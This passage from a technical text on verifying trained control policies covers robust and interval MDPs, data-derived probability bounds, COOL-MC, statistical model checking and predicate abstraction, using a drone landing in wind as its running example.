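A lower bound of zero needs separate treatment because it lets the adversary remove a transition. If both crashing and landing could have probability zero, the adversary could keep the drone in the air forever, just as the updraught did. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the search for states with probability 0 or 1 is the same as in an ordinary MDP, and so are the automata needed for temporal requirements. Without stability, the adversary can change which states are reachable, and checking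 temporal requirements in general means solving a game.

For stable models, Bahmani and colleagues fix the adversary's distributions, find the controller's best policy by linear programming, then re-sort the successors to get new distributions, and repeat. On a model with 1,600 states, this converged after about five rounds. Their largest drone model had 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions. Such a high ratio is typical of interval models, where a state can have very many successors.

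### When one unknown affects several states

The one-step equation lets the adversary choose a distribution in each state independently of its choices in other states. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning it is a product of separate sets, one for each state. Interval MDPs always have this form, but a single unknown quantity often affects several states at once.

Suppose the drone has to survive an approach and then a touchdown in wind from an unknown direction. A tailwind is bad for the approach, and a headwind is bad for the touchdown.

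| Wind | Crash in approach | Crash in touchdown | Crash overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind throughout | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| Headwind throughout | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| Tailwind, then headwind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0975 |

A verifier who assumes rectangularity gets the risk in the last row. That figure is correct if the wind can turn during the landing. If it can't, the figure overstates the risk by more than half, and a drone that meets an 8 per cent limit fails the check.

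A static adversary picks one member of 𝒫 before the run and keeps it, while a dynamic adversary picks again at every step. The static version suits a quantity that is constant but unknown, such as the failure rate of a motor. The dynamic version suits conditions that can change during the run, such as weather.

When the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, the two adversaries can do equal damage. Under such a policy, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, whose actions in state s are the distributions in 𝒫(s, π(s)). As before, it loses nothing by always making the same choice in the same state.

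With linked states the two come apart, as the table shows. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, proves that if a dynamic adversary sees the present state before it picks, its worst case is that of a static adversary on the smallest rectangular set containing 𝒫. For a wind that can change at every step, then, rectangularity costs nothing. (An adversary that has to commit before seeing the state is weaker. It must act on a belief about where the system is, so it faces a problem of partial observation.)

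A controller with memory can also learn what a static adversary has chosen. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the adversary decides at the start which is which. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin every time. With memory, the controller can toss a coin once, see where the action led, and choose correctly from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent for each step of delay, the worst-case values are about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. Memory does not help against a dynamic adversary in this example. A network that sees only the current sensor readings cannot exploit this kind of regularity, however well it is trained.

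### Why linked states are hard

Computing the worst case against a static adversary with an arbitrary convex set is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the hard problem of deciding whether a given list of one-way roads between n cities allows a round trip that visits every city exactly once.

Each city becomes a state, and the controller has nothing to decide. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving each city must add up to 1, and the set also requires this of the roads entering each city. The controller earns a reward of 1 at every visit to the home city, so the adversary tries to make returns as slow as possible. The rule about entering roads limits the average time between visits to n steps. With discount factor γ, the total reward can therefore never be below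 1/(1 − γⁿ). It equals this number only if every return takes exactly n steps, which the adversary can arrange only if the round trip through all n cities exists. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the road problem quickly. The difficulty comes from the rule about entering roads, because it links probabilities that belong to different states.

Several cases lie between full independence and arbitrary links. When the controller has several actions, the set of possible transition distributions may be independent for each state-action pair, or only for each state, in which case the distributions for two actions in the same state depend on each other. The distinction disappears once a policy picks a single action in each state.

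| Uncertainty set | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each state and action | Evaluate a given policy | Polynomial time |
| Independent for each state and action | Is there a policy that reaches a given value? | In NP |
| Independent for each state only | Is there a policy that reaches a given value? | In PSPACE |
| Linked by a fixed number of parameters | Does a reachability bound always hold? | In both NP and co-NP |
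| Linked by any number of parameters | Does a reachability bound always hold? | In ∀ℝ |
| Any convex set | Evaluate a given policy | NP-hard |

The first three results, from Pérez (2026), *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, concern discounted rewards and sets described by linear inequalities. The two on parameters come from Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if someone can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and in co-NP if the same is true of "no". PSPACE contains problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. ∀ℝ contains problems that reduce to asking whether a formula built from polynomial inequalities is true for all real values of its variables.

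The first row is the relevant one for a trained network, because training has already fixed the policy. Pérez writes the evaluation as a linear program with one constraint for every distribution in the set, and linear programming duality replaces these infinitely many constraints with a small number per state. Finding the best policy, the problem in the second row, is harder. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for parity games, a family of two-player games for which researchers have long sought such a method. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, though, policy iteration finds the best policy in polynomial time.

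Very few ways of linking states keep the one-step equation usable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, identified the compact sets for which the solution of the one-step equations equals the true worst case, whatever the policy, rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. A compact set 𝒫 qualifies exactly when, however we assign payoffs to the transitions, a single member of 𝒫 is worst in every state at once. The two-phase landing fails this test because no steady wind is worst for both phases.

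Among convex compact sets, only the rectangular ones pass. To see why, pick any corner of the set of distributions in each state, and choose payoffs that make this corner the only worst choice there. By the property, some member of 𝒫 is worst everywhere, so it must combine all the corners we picked. Hence 𝒫 contains every combination of corners, and by convexity everything in between. (Sets with curved edges need an extra limiting argument.)

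If the rewards never depend on the next state, some sets with linked states do work with the one-step equations. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the answer for such a set is always the same as for the smallest rectangular set containing it, so using the linked set doesn't make the result any less pessimistic.

### Bounds from data

The intervals have to come from somewhere, and one common source is Hoeffding's inequality. If an event has probability p and occurs in a share q of n independent trials, then

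Pr(|q − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²).

Set the right-hand side equal to d, the chance of error we are willing to accept, and solve for n:

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

Estimating one probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (e = 0.01, d = 0.05) takes 18,445 trials. If a model has 10,000 probabilities, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so setting d = 0.05/10,000 for each keeps the overall confidence at 95 per cent or more. That takes about 64,500 trials for each probability, or 3.5 times as many, though the same trials from a state can be used to estimate the probabilities of all its successors. Reducing d adds relatively few trials because n depends on its logarithm, whereas halving e quadruples n.

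An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can make a drone fail verification even when its true risk is within the limit. Suppose engineers record the drone's steps in steady gusts, and the observed frequencies exactly match the true probabilities. Three intervals with this error that hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence require about 23,900 steps. They put the crash probability between 0.02 and 0.04, landing between 0.26 and 0.28, and flying on between 0.69 and 0.71. The sorting procedure picks 0.04, 0.26 and 0.70, so the worst-case risk of an eventual crash is 0.04/0.30, or about 0.133. A drone whose true risk is 0.10 would therefore fail a 12 per cent limit. Reducing the error to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.103 but requires about 2.4 million steps. Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary, especially for rare events, because it doesn't account for the smaller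 fluctuations of frequencies near zero.

Sampling each state separately gives a convenient rectangular set. The resulting guarantee is that the risk is below the bound unless the data were unusually misleading, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee also requires independent trials with a constant probability, so the engineers must not pool data from calm and gusty days.

The interval around a rare event's estimated probability can include zero even when the event has been observed. For example, an estimated crash rate of 0.005 with an error of 0.01 gives an interval from 0 to 0.015. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability, but the lower bound on that probability can still be zero. Stability must therefore be checked, or imposed by a separate argument.

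If weather records give trustworthy odds for each kind of day, letting the adversary choose any day ignores that information. Suilen and colleagues describe an alternative in which the weather follows a known distribution and sets each day's transition probabilities. One can then seek a bound that holds on, for example, 99 per cent of days. The bound depends on whether the operator can see the weather before choosing a policy or must use a single policy for all days, which is generally harder to find.

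### When the controller can still choose

Now give the drone a second action, "divert", which sends it to an empty field. Whatever the wind, it crashes on the way with probability 0.01 and ends safely with probability 0.99. If the controller's choice is still open, the model is a stochastic game, and its one-step equation has a minimum over the controller's actions outside the maximum over the wind:

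x = min(0.01, max(0.02 + 0.4x, 0.03 + 0.7x)).

The solution is 0.01, which is the risk of diverting at once. This is the best policy, because descending for one step before diverting would carry a risk of 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. The trained policy, which always descends, has a risk of 0.10. Checking only the trained policy would give its correct risk but would not show that nine tenths of that risk was avoidable. A drone that always diverts never reaches its pad, so a sensible requirement would also include landing.

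Robust MDPs are stochastic games in another form. In each state s, the controller chooses an action a, which leads to an intermediate position (s, a). The adversary then chooses a distribution from 𝒫(s, a), and chance draws the next state from it. For intervals, the adversary needs only the corners of 𝒫(s, a), so the game is finite, though it can be exponentially larger than the interval model. A game can also be translated into a robust MDP, because giving every successor the interval [0, 1] lets the adversary choose any successor, as an opponent in a game would.

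In this construction the adversary sees the controller's action before moving. The order makes no difference if the uncertainty set is independent for each state and action, but it matters if the set is independent only for each state. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose probabilities depend on the same unknown number. An adversary that sees the action can hold the expected reward down to 55, while one that must choose without seeing it can only hold the reward down to 75. In the game that matches this second case, both players move at the same time, and the controller may need to randomise.

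In late 2024, Suilen and colleagues reported that the model checkers PRISM and Storm could both check basic interval MDPs, and that PRISM had slightly better modelling support while Storm had better support for shared parameters. There was little general support for uncertainty sets of other shapes. PRISM-games and Storm's extension Tempest handle stochastic games, and Berthon and colleagues note that PRISM's implementation includes games with simultaneous moves.

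A controller can also be given a choice of actions. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute the largest set of allowed actions for which every policy that uses only those actions meets the requirement, whatever probabilities the adversary picks. In their example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action gets there directly with probability 0.78, while a gentler one is safer at each step but has to succeed twice. If the probabilities may be off by 0.1, only the fast action is allowed, because the error affects the gentler one twice. If better data reduce the possible error to 0.05, both actions are allowed, which gives the controller more freedom.

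The method handled models with hundreds of thousands of states on a laptop. Huynh and colleagues suggest using such a collection of policies as a safety filter, which would let a learned controller choose freely among the allowed actions and block the rest. Their experiments, on tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and warehouse navigation, compare the collections with single computed policies and do not include a trained network.

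## Running the trained policy inside the model, exhaustively or by sampling

The calculations so far need only one thing from a trained network: the action it picks in each state. The simplest way to find out is to run it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that does this for every state the controller can reach. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's language, and the tool builds the induced model in a loop:

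1. Start in the initial state.
2. Run the network on that state to get its action.
3. Look up that action in the MDP and add every next state to which it gives a positive probability. Ignore the other actions.
4. Do the same for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. Pass the result to Storm, which computes the probability of failure.

For the drone, this loop runs the network once, in the state "flying", and ends with three states.

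### Why states matter more than neurons

COOL-MC runs the network without analyzing its internals, computing one output for one input at a time, as the drone would in flight. A step-wise verifier must analyze every input in a region at once, which can take exponentially longer as the network grows. With COOL-MC, doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the time for each run of the network, but adding a variable to the model can multiply the number of runs by ten.

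*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of bridge maintenance, uses a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, or roughly 800,000 weights, and the tool needed about 2 milliseconds per state. The table compares the full MDP with the part the trained policy reaches. The time for the bridges includes Storm's calculation, while the other times cover only building the model.

| Task | States in MDP | Transitions in MDP | States reached | Transitions reached | Time |
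|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 s |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50.9 million | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 s |
| Avoiding obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1.08 million | 119 million | 1.00 million | 29 million | 3,106 s |
| Avoiding obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3.15 million | 360 million | 2.99 million | 89 million | 6,619 s |

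On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could not hold the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid, but it checked the induced model in under four minutes. On the 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC still built the induced model, but Storm failed to check it.

How much the policy shrinks the model depends on how much of each step is random. In the taxi task, an action leads to about two possible next states, and the policy confines the taxi to 3 per cent of the MDP. On the 10 × 10 grid, two obstacles move at random, so an action leads to about 29 possible next states, and the system can reach almost every state whatever the controller does. The policy removes three quarters of the transitions but only 7 per cent of the states.

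### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one. The original COOL-MC simplified such a policy by always following its likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep all the actions and fold their probabilities into the model:

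P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summing over all actions a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. In their example, the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The next state is therefore B with probability 0.06, C with 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, and D with 0.42.

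Simplifying a policy to its likeliest actions can give a badly wrong result. In a version of the video game Crazy Climber, where a climber dodges falling objects, the likeliest actions never lead to a collision, so the simplified policy has a collision probability of 0. The real policy has a collision probability of 1, because the query has no time limit and the policy can take a rare action at every step. Similarly, a drone that hovers forever and cuts its motors with probability 0.001 per step will crash with probability 1, although its likeliest action is always safe. In an obstacle game with a limit of 100 steps, the calculations for the simplified and real policies both gave 0.84.

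Accurate verification takes longer here because networks of this kind usually give every action at least a tiny probability. In all three games that Gross and Spieker tested, the real policy could reach every state of the MDP. In the obstacle game, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

### What a case study can find

In the bridge study, Gross modelled three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and every year the policy chooses how much work to do on each, within a budget that refills every four years. Under this policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55 per cent. A calculation on the full MDP shows that a better policy could reduce it to 0. The deterioration rates are synthetic, so these figures apply only to the model.

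Because the loop is easy to repeat, the check can also be rerun with changes to the network's input. Gross altered the date given to the network so that it always fell in the last four years of the plan, and left the bridges unchanged. The failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent. Because a failure after year 20 does not reduce the reward, the policy had learned to neglect the bridges near the end of the plan, which its average reward in training would not have revealed.

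Another test gave the network the first bridge's condition in three levels instead of ten. The failure probability hardly changed, so for this policy and this model, coarser inspections of that bridge would be enough.

### Language models as policies

Anything that turns a state into an action can replace the network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses language models. For each state, a program writes a prompt with the rules of the task and the current situation, the model answers, and a parser extracts the action. The verification result applies to the prompt, model and parser together, so a different prompt could change it.

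This is possible because the model receives no earlier moves, so its output depends only on the present state, and because fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always produces the same output. The experiments compared five small open models that run on a single computer with a network trained for each task.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
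|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the second task, Frozen Lake, a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to fetch a frisbee and slips sideways two times out of three. Mistral's perfect score there is weak evidence of skill, because its player stays out of the water but can reach only four states. Any route to the frisbee passes through at least seven, so the player can never get to it. DeepSeek's zeros on the taxi task also call for caution, because the software had to replace two unusable answers with a default action.

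When the policy is a language model, the time each query takes matters again. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five models, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake, compared with three seconds for Gemma 3n.

Fixing the seed also limits the result to that seed. A language model ordinarily draws its words at random, so another seed could produce a different policy with a different risk. The method for random policies would cover all seeds if it had the probability of each action, but the software that ran the models did not provide these probabilities.

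### Language models as authors of policies

These models are small and already old. A year later, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used two much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write policies instead of acting as them. The language model lists every weight of a small neural network as a number, and the network is not trained.

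This is less strange than it sounds, because simple networks can express rules exactly. Their neurons apply the function relu(z) = max(0, z). If f is a whole number, such as the taxi's fuel level, then

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such tests, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both hold. A language model can therefore decide on a rule in words, such as "refuel when the tank is low", and translate it into weights.

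Gross ran both models on three tasks with three seeds each. All 18 networks reached the highest probability any policy can achieve, which is 0.822 for fetching the frisbee on Frozen Lake and 1 for the taxi and the stock market. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest MDP had 16,496 states. Gross set the temperature to 0 so the models always picked the most likely next word, but a cloud service may still return different answers to the same prompt. This variation does not affect the verification, because the weights are fixed once written and anyone can repeat the check.

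The check is useful even when the network looks nearly perfect. One requirement was that the taxi finish two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. Gross then showed the language model the states where the network was wrong. The corrected network was right in 98.4 per cent of them but met the requirement with probability 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

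The states the taxi visits explain both results. The first network's mistakes lay in states it never reached. The second made few mistakes, but one bad action in a state that every run passes through breaks the requirement every time. For the same reason, a proof does not cover what happens after its task ends. When Gross checked six networks built for two taxi jobs on a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

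### Where the adversary went

In all these case studies, Storm receives a Markov chain, because the policy has already made every choice in the model. No adversary is left, so there is no worst case to compute. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of hospital platelet stocks, presents this as an advantage because the chain is smaller than the MDP. That is reasonable when everything outside the controller has known probabilities.

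The only open choices in the drone's PRISM model are "calm" and "gusty". If we gave this model to COOL-MC, it would treat them as actions for the network to choose, so the network would control the wind. Assigning probabilities to the wind instead would understate the risk, as the fair coin did earlier.

To keep the adversary, the model has to record who makes each choice, and the loop has to treat the two kinds differently:

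```
for each new state s:
    a = policy(s)
    for each wind w:
        add the distribution P(s, a, w, ·) as a separate option in s
```

The result is the induced MDP defined at the start, in which only the wind is nondeterministic, and the query `Pmax` gives the worst-case probability. The network still runs once per state, but the loop may reach more states because it must explore every possible wind, and Storm must solve an MDP instead of a Markov chain.

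*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) comes close to handling both kinds of uncertainty. Its model has a variable that records whose turn it is, which a model with an adversary would need. But the opponents are also trained networks, so the result is again a chain. For a simplified Pokémon battle near its end, this chain had 6,720 states, while the full model had over 31 million and did not fit in memory. On a complete battle, the method had not finished after 24 hours. The probabilities hold only against that one opponent, and a player with a different style might do much better. Leaving the opponent's choices open in the model would cover every style.

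*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) verifies policies that run on quantum circuits and includes hardware errors, but with known probabilities.

The one exception is a feature of the original tool, which Gross and colleagues illustrate with a taxi whose fuel gauge does not distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. They run the network on all three readings and allow every action it outputs for any of them. The result is an MDP, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities over all ways of choosing among the allowed actions. For the drone, the same feature could cover an altimeter that is off by a metre or two. It would not cover the wind, because the adversary can choose only among the controller's actions.

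### Estimating the risk from runs

When there are too many states to list, one can run the policy in the model many times and count the failures. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) does this with modes, a simulator from the same family of tools as mcsta. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, gets an action back, and draws the next state. It stores only the run in progress, so its memory use does not grow with the size of the model.

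The test case is Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid has to cross a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction, and with probability 0.2 the change fails, as if the road were slippery. The simulator estimated the probability of a crash from every cell to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence.

On the smallest map, most of these probabilities were below 0.1, but on the two larger maps they exceeded 0.5 over significant areas. When Gros and colleagues raised the chance of slipping to 0.5, the network matched the best possible policy only near the finish.

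Some of the failures did not show up in the training data. On one map, 20,000 extra rounds of training slightly raised the average reward but also created an area near the start from which the car reached the finish less than a quarter of the time. On a ring-shaped map, a network trained only from the starting line found the lower route first and never learned the upper one.

The number of runs needed depends on the required accuracy and hardly at all on the number of states. Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,445 runs for this accuracy for any model. When Gros and colleagues enlarged one map until the MDP had almost 150 million states, the number of runs per cell barely rose, though each run took longer because the car had further to drive. Half-trained networks needed the most runs because their results vary most, while networks that nearly always crash are as easy to assess as those that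 nearly always finish.

### The price of rare events

An error of 0.01 is acceptable for a toy car but not for an aircraft. If no run ends in a crash, the estimated risk is 0, but a true risk of nearly one crash in a hundred landings is still within the error.

To bound a small risk, we can ask how many runs without a failure would be convincing. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in a million, we need n large enough that a risk of one in a million would have shown up with probability 0.95:

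(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / 0.000001, or about 3 million.

The number of runs this test needs is roughly 3 divided by the risk limit, or 3 million for a limit of one in a million. All of them must succeed, and if one fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. A good policy can fail the test by bad luck, since one whose true risk is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. Passing the test only puts an upper bound on the risk. Estimating a risk of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes about 384 million runs.

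Whether this is practical depends on the simulator. The Racetrack network took 1 to 4 milliseconds per decision, and a landing in gusts takes 3.3 steps on average. At that speed, 3 million landings would take 3 to 11 hours on one processor. In a detailed flight simulator that takes a minute per landing, they would take almost six years, though many computers could share the work.

An exhaustive check does not have this drawback. In the bridge study, COOL-MC took less than a minute to compute, from 27,033 states, that the probability of the budget ever running out is 1.17 in a million. A simulation would need over 300 million runs to estimate that probability to within 10 per cent.

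### Sampling adversaries

So far, the network has made every open choice, leaving none to the simulator. If the choice of wind is also left open, the simulator needs a rule for making it, and the estimate holds only for that rule, however many runs there are. With two kinds of wind to choose from in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, adversaries that always choose the same wind in the same state, which is too many to simulate.

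One can still try some of the adversaries. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) describes the basic idea of picking adversaries at random, estimating the risk under each, and keeping the highest estimate. Storing the adversaries is difficult, because a table of an adversary's choice in every state would take as much memory as the list of states that simulation was supposed to avoid.

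The solution is to compute each choice when the run needs it. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, represent an adversary by a 32-bit number σ. When a run reaches a state s with k options, the simulator joins σ and s into one string of bits, applies a hash function H, and takes option number

(H(σ, s) mod k) + 1.

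The whole adversary can be stored in four bytes, as σ, because a hash function scrambles its input in a fixed way. The same σ always gives the same choice in the same state, as an adversary without memory should, and a different σ gives unrelated choices.

Suppose the drone descends through 20 levels, and at each one the adversary chooses either gusts, which crash it with probability 0.01, or calm air, which is harmless. The worst adversary chooses gusts at every level, for a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. A typical random adversary chooses them at about ten levels, for a risk of 9.6 per cent. The worst of 1,000 random adversaries will probably choose them at 17 levels or so, for a risk of 15.7 per cent. That is fairly close to the true worst case, but if the limit is 17 per cent, the drone appears to pass when it should fail.

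Sampling works far less well on other models. Suppose the drone crashes only if the wind follows one exact pattern of calm and gusts through all 20 levels. There are about a million possible patterns, so 1,000 samples have a 0.1 per cent chance of including the one that causes the crash. The other 99.9 per cent of the time, the reported risk is 0. With more than 32 such levels, there are more patterns than 32-bit numbers, so there may be no σ that produces the crash pattern.

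Testing many adversaries also raises the chance that some estimate is wrong by luck, and the search picks out the highest estimates. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the permitted probability of error among all the adversaries. With 1,000 adversaries, an accuracy of 0.01 and joint confidence of 95 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 53,000 runs for each adversary, compared with 18,445 for a single adversary tested alone.

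If every candidate adversary got the same number of runs, most runs would go to obviously harmless ones. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proposes giving each candidate a few runs, dropping the weak ones, and giving their runs to the rest. If a single estimate would normally need N runs, this can cut the total number of runs by a factor of more than N / (2 + log₂ N), which is over 1,100 for N = 18,445. However, a few unlucky runs could eliminate the worst adversary early.

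Whatever the sampling budget, the highest risk in the sample is only a lower bound on the worst case, apart from statistical error. *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024) makes the same point about maximum rewards, which the method underestimates unless the sample contains an optimal strategy and the search recognises it. Showing that a drone is safe requires an upper bound on its risk. Sampling can therefore show that the drone fails its requirement, if some sampled wind crashes it too often, but the drone may still be unsafe if none does.

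The simulator modes already has both parts of a test for trained policies, since it can use a network to choose the drone's action and a hash function to choose the wind. Such a test would take little computation and could be used to look for dangerous winds before attempting a proof. But no finite number of samples would amount to a proof. As D'Argenio and colleagues explain, an upper bound would require knowing how likely a randomly drawn strategy is to be optimal, and finding that probability is essentially as hard as solving the original problem.

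## Grouping states by predicates when there are too many to list

A verifier can treat many states as one to get an upper bound on the risk without listing every state. Predicate abstraction groups states by predicates, which here are linear conditions on the state's variables, such as "height ≤ 10" or "height + drift ≤ 12". States that satisfy the same predicates form one group, and each group becomes a state of a smaller model. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ groups, however many states the original model has.

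*Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, by Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, introduced a model checker that builds such models for probabilistic systems. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), extends the idea to trained networks, with no limit on the length of a run. Its method also keeps the adversary, which COOL-MC's Markov chains lack. The policy picks an action, such as "descend", and the adversary picks a version of that action, such as descending in calm air or in gusts. The variables must be bounded integers.

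### Building the merged model

In the earlier example of a two-phase landing in a steady headwind, the crash probability is 0.01 in the approach, 0.05 in the touchdown and 0.0595 overall. Let k be the number of phases still to come, which is 2 at the start and 0 after landing. If the model also records the battery charge, from 1 to 100, and the drone's position on a 100 by 100 grid, there are a million states for each value of k.

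The merged model has a move out of a group if at least one state in the group can make that move under the policy. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, finds these moves. For a group A and one version of an action a, it looks for a state s such that:

- s belongs to A;
- this version of a is possible in s;
- its random outcomes lead from s to a given list of groups;
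- the network picks a in s, so π(s) = a.

The last condition takes the most computation to check because it contains the whole network. Each hidden neuron applies relu, which gives the solver two cases, so two layers of 64 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. Solvers built for networks rule out most of these without trying each one. Vinzent and colleagues use one called Marabou and first let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier. If no fractional state meets the conditions, no whole-number state does either.

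Each query covers one step, so it needs only one copy of the network, however long the run.

Merging states makes the adversary stronger, because it can also choose which member of a group the drone is in, and choose again on the next visit. If the only predicate is "crashed", the group "not crashed" contains both phases of the landing, without recording which comes next. The adversary can then repeat the touchdown forever, so the crash risk x satisfies x = 0.05 + 0.95x, which gives x = 1.

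Adding the predicates k ≥ 1 and k ≤ 1 splits "not crashed" into three groups, one for each value of k, and the computed risk falls to the correct 0.0595. These three groups replace three million states. The predicates can leave out charge and position if the network descends whatever their values. The solver shows that it does by finding no state in the first two groups where the network chooses another action.

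If the merged model is safe, so is the policy. We can show this by giving each state the worst-case failure probability of its group, then applying the Bellman equation once to the original states. Each state's options under the policy are also options of its group, so none of these probabilities can increase. By the test that Storm's certificates use for upper bounds, each one is therefore at least as large as the state's true risk. However, a safe policy can have an unsafe merged model, as the risk of 1 for a fairly safe landing shows.

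### Searching for the right predicates

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement finds the predicates automatically. It starts with very few groups and splits them only when the merged model gives a false alarm. A counterexample here is an adversary and a start group for which the failure probability exceeds the limit. The algorithm of Vinzent and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with one predicate, the condition that defines an unsafe state.
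2. Find the adversary and start group with the highest failure probability, building only as much of the merged model as this requires. If the probability is within the limit, report that the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, list this adversary's paths to an unsafe state, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the limit. Check that the system allows each path, leaving the network aside.
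4. Compute the largest part of this total that a single start state can produce. If it is too small, list more paths, unless the remaining ones could not make up the difference or have become too improbable to pursue.
5. Check that the network can follow each of the paths that count towards this total, and that it can follow all of them from one start state.
6. If every check succeeds, report that the policy is unsafe. If one fails, add predicates and return to step 2.

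The checks that involve the network come last because they cost the most.

For the two-phase landing with an 8 per cent limit, the first merged model has a risk of 1. The adversary's most probable path is an immediate touchdown that ends in a crash, with probability 0.05. The system does not allow this path, because every landing starts with the approach. A touchdown requires k = 1, which the algorithm turns into two predicates, k ≥ 1 and k ≤ 1. In the second round the risk is 0.0595, which is below the limit, so the policy is safe.

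If the wind can turn between the phases, the risk is 0.0975, the sum of the probabilities of two crash paths (0.05 and 0.0475). Both paths are real and start from the same state, so the algorithm reports that the policy is unsafe.

*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) shows that whenever a failure probability is strictly above a limit, finitely many failing paths together have a probability above that limit. Step 3 relies on this result.

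### Four ways a counterexample can be false

The system does not allow a path if no single run can make its steps in order, even when each step on its own is possible from some state in the group. The immediate touchdown is an example.

**The network does not follow a path.** Suppose the network wrongly cuts the motors four metres above the pad when the battery charge is below 5. Every flight starts with a full battery and reaches that height with a charge of about 80. If no predicate tests the charge, the merged model contains a crash that never happens. The system allows this crash because a different controller could cut the motors at any charge, so only the network's choices prevent it.

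To remove this crash, the algorithm compares the state the run really reaches, with charge 80, to the state the solver found, with charge 4, and adds predicates that separate them, such as "charge > 4". *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, developed this method for systems without probabilities. The method only approximates the boundary between the states where the network cuts the motors and those where it does not, so it may need several rounds.

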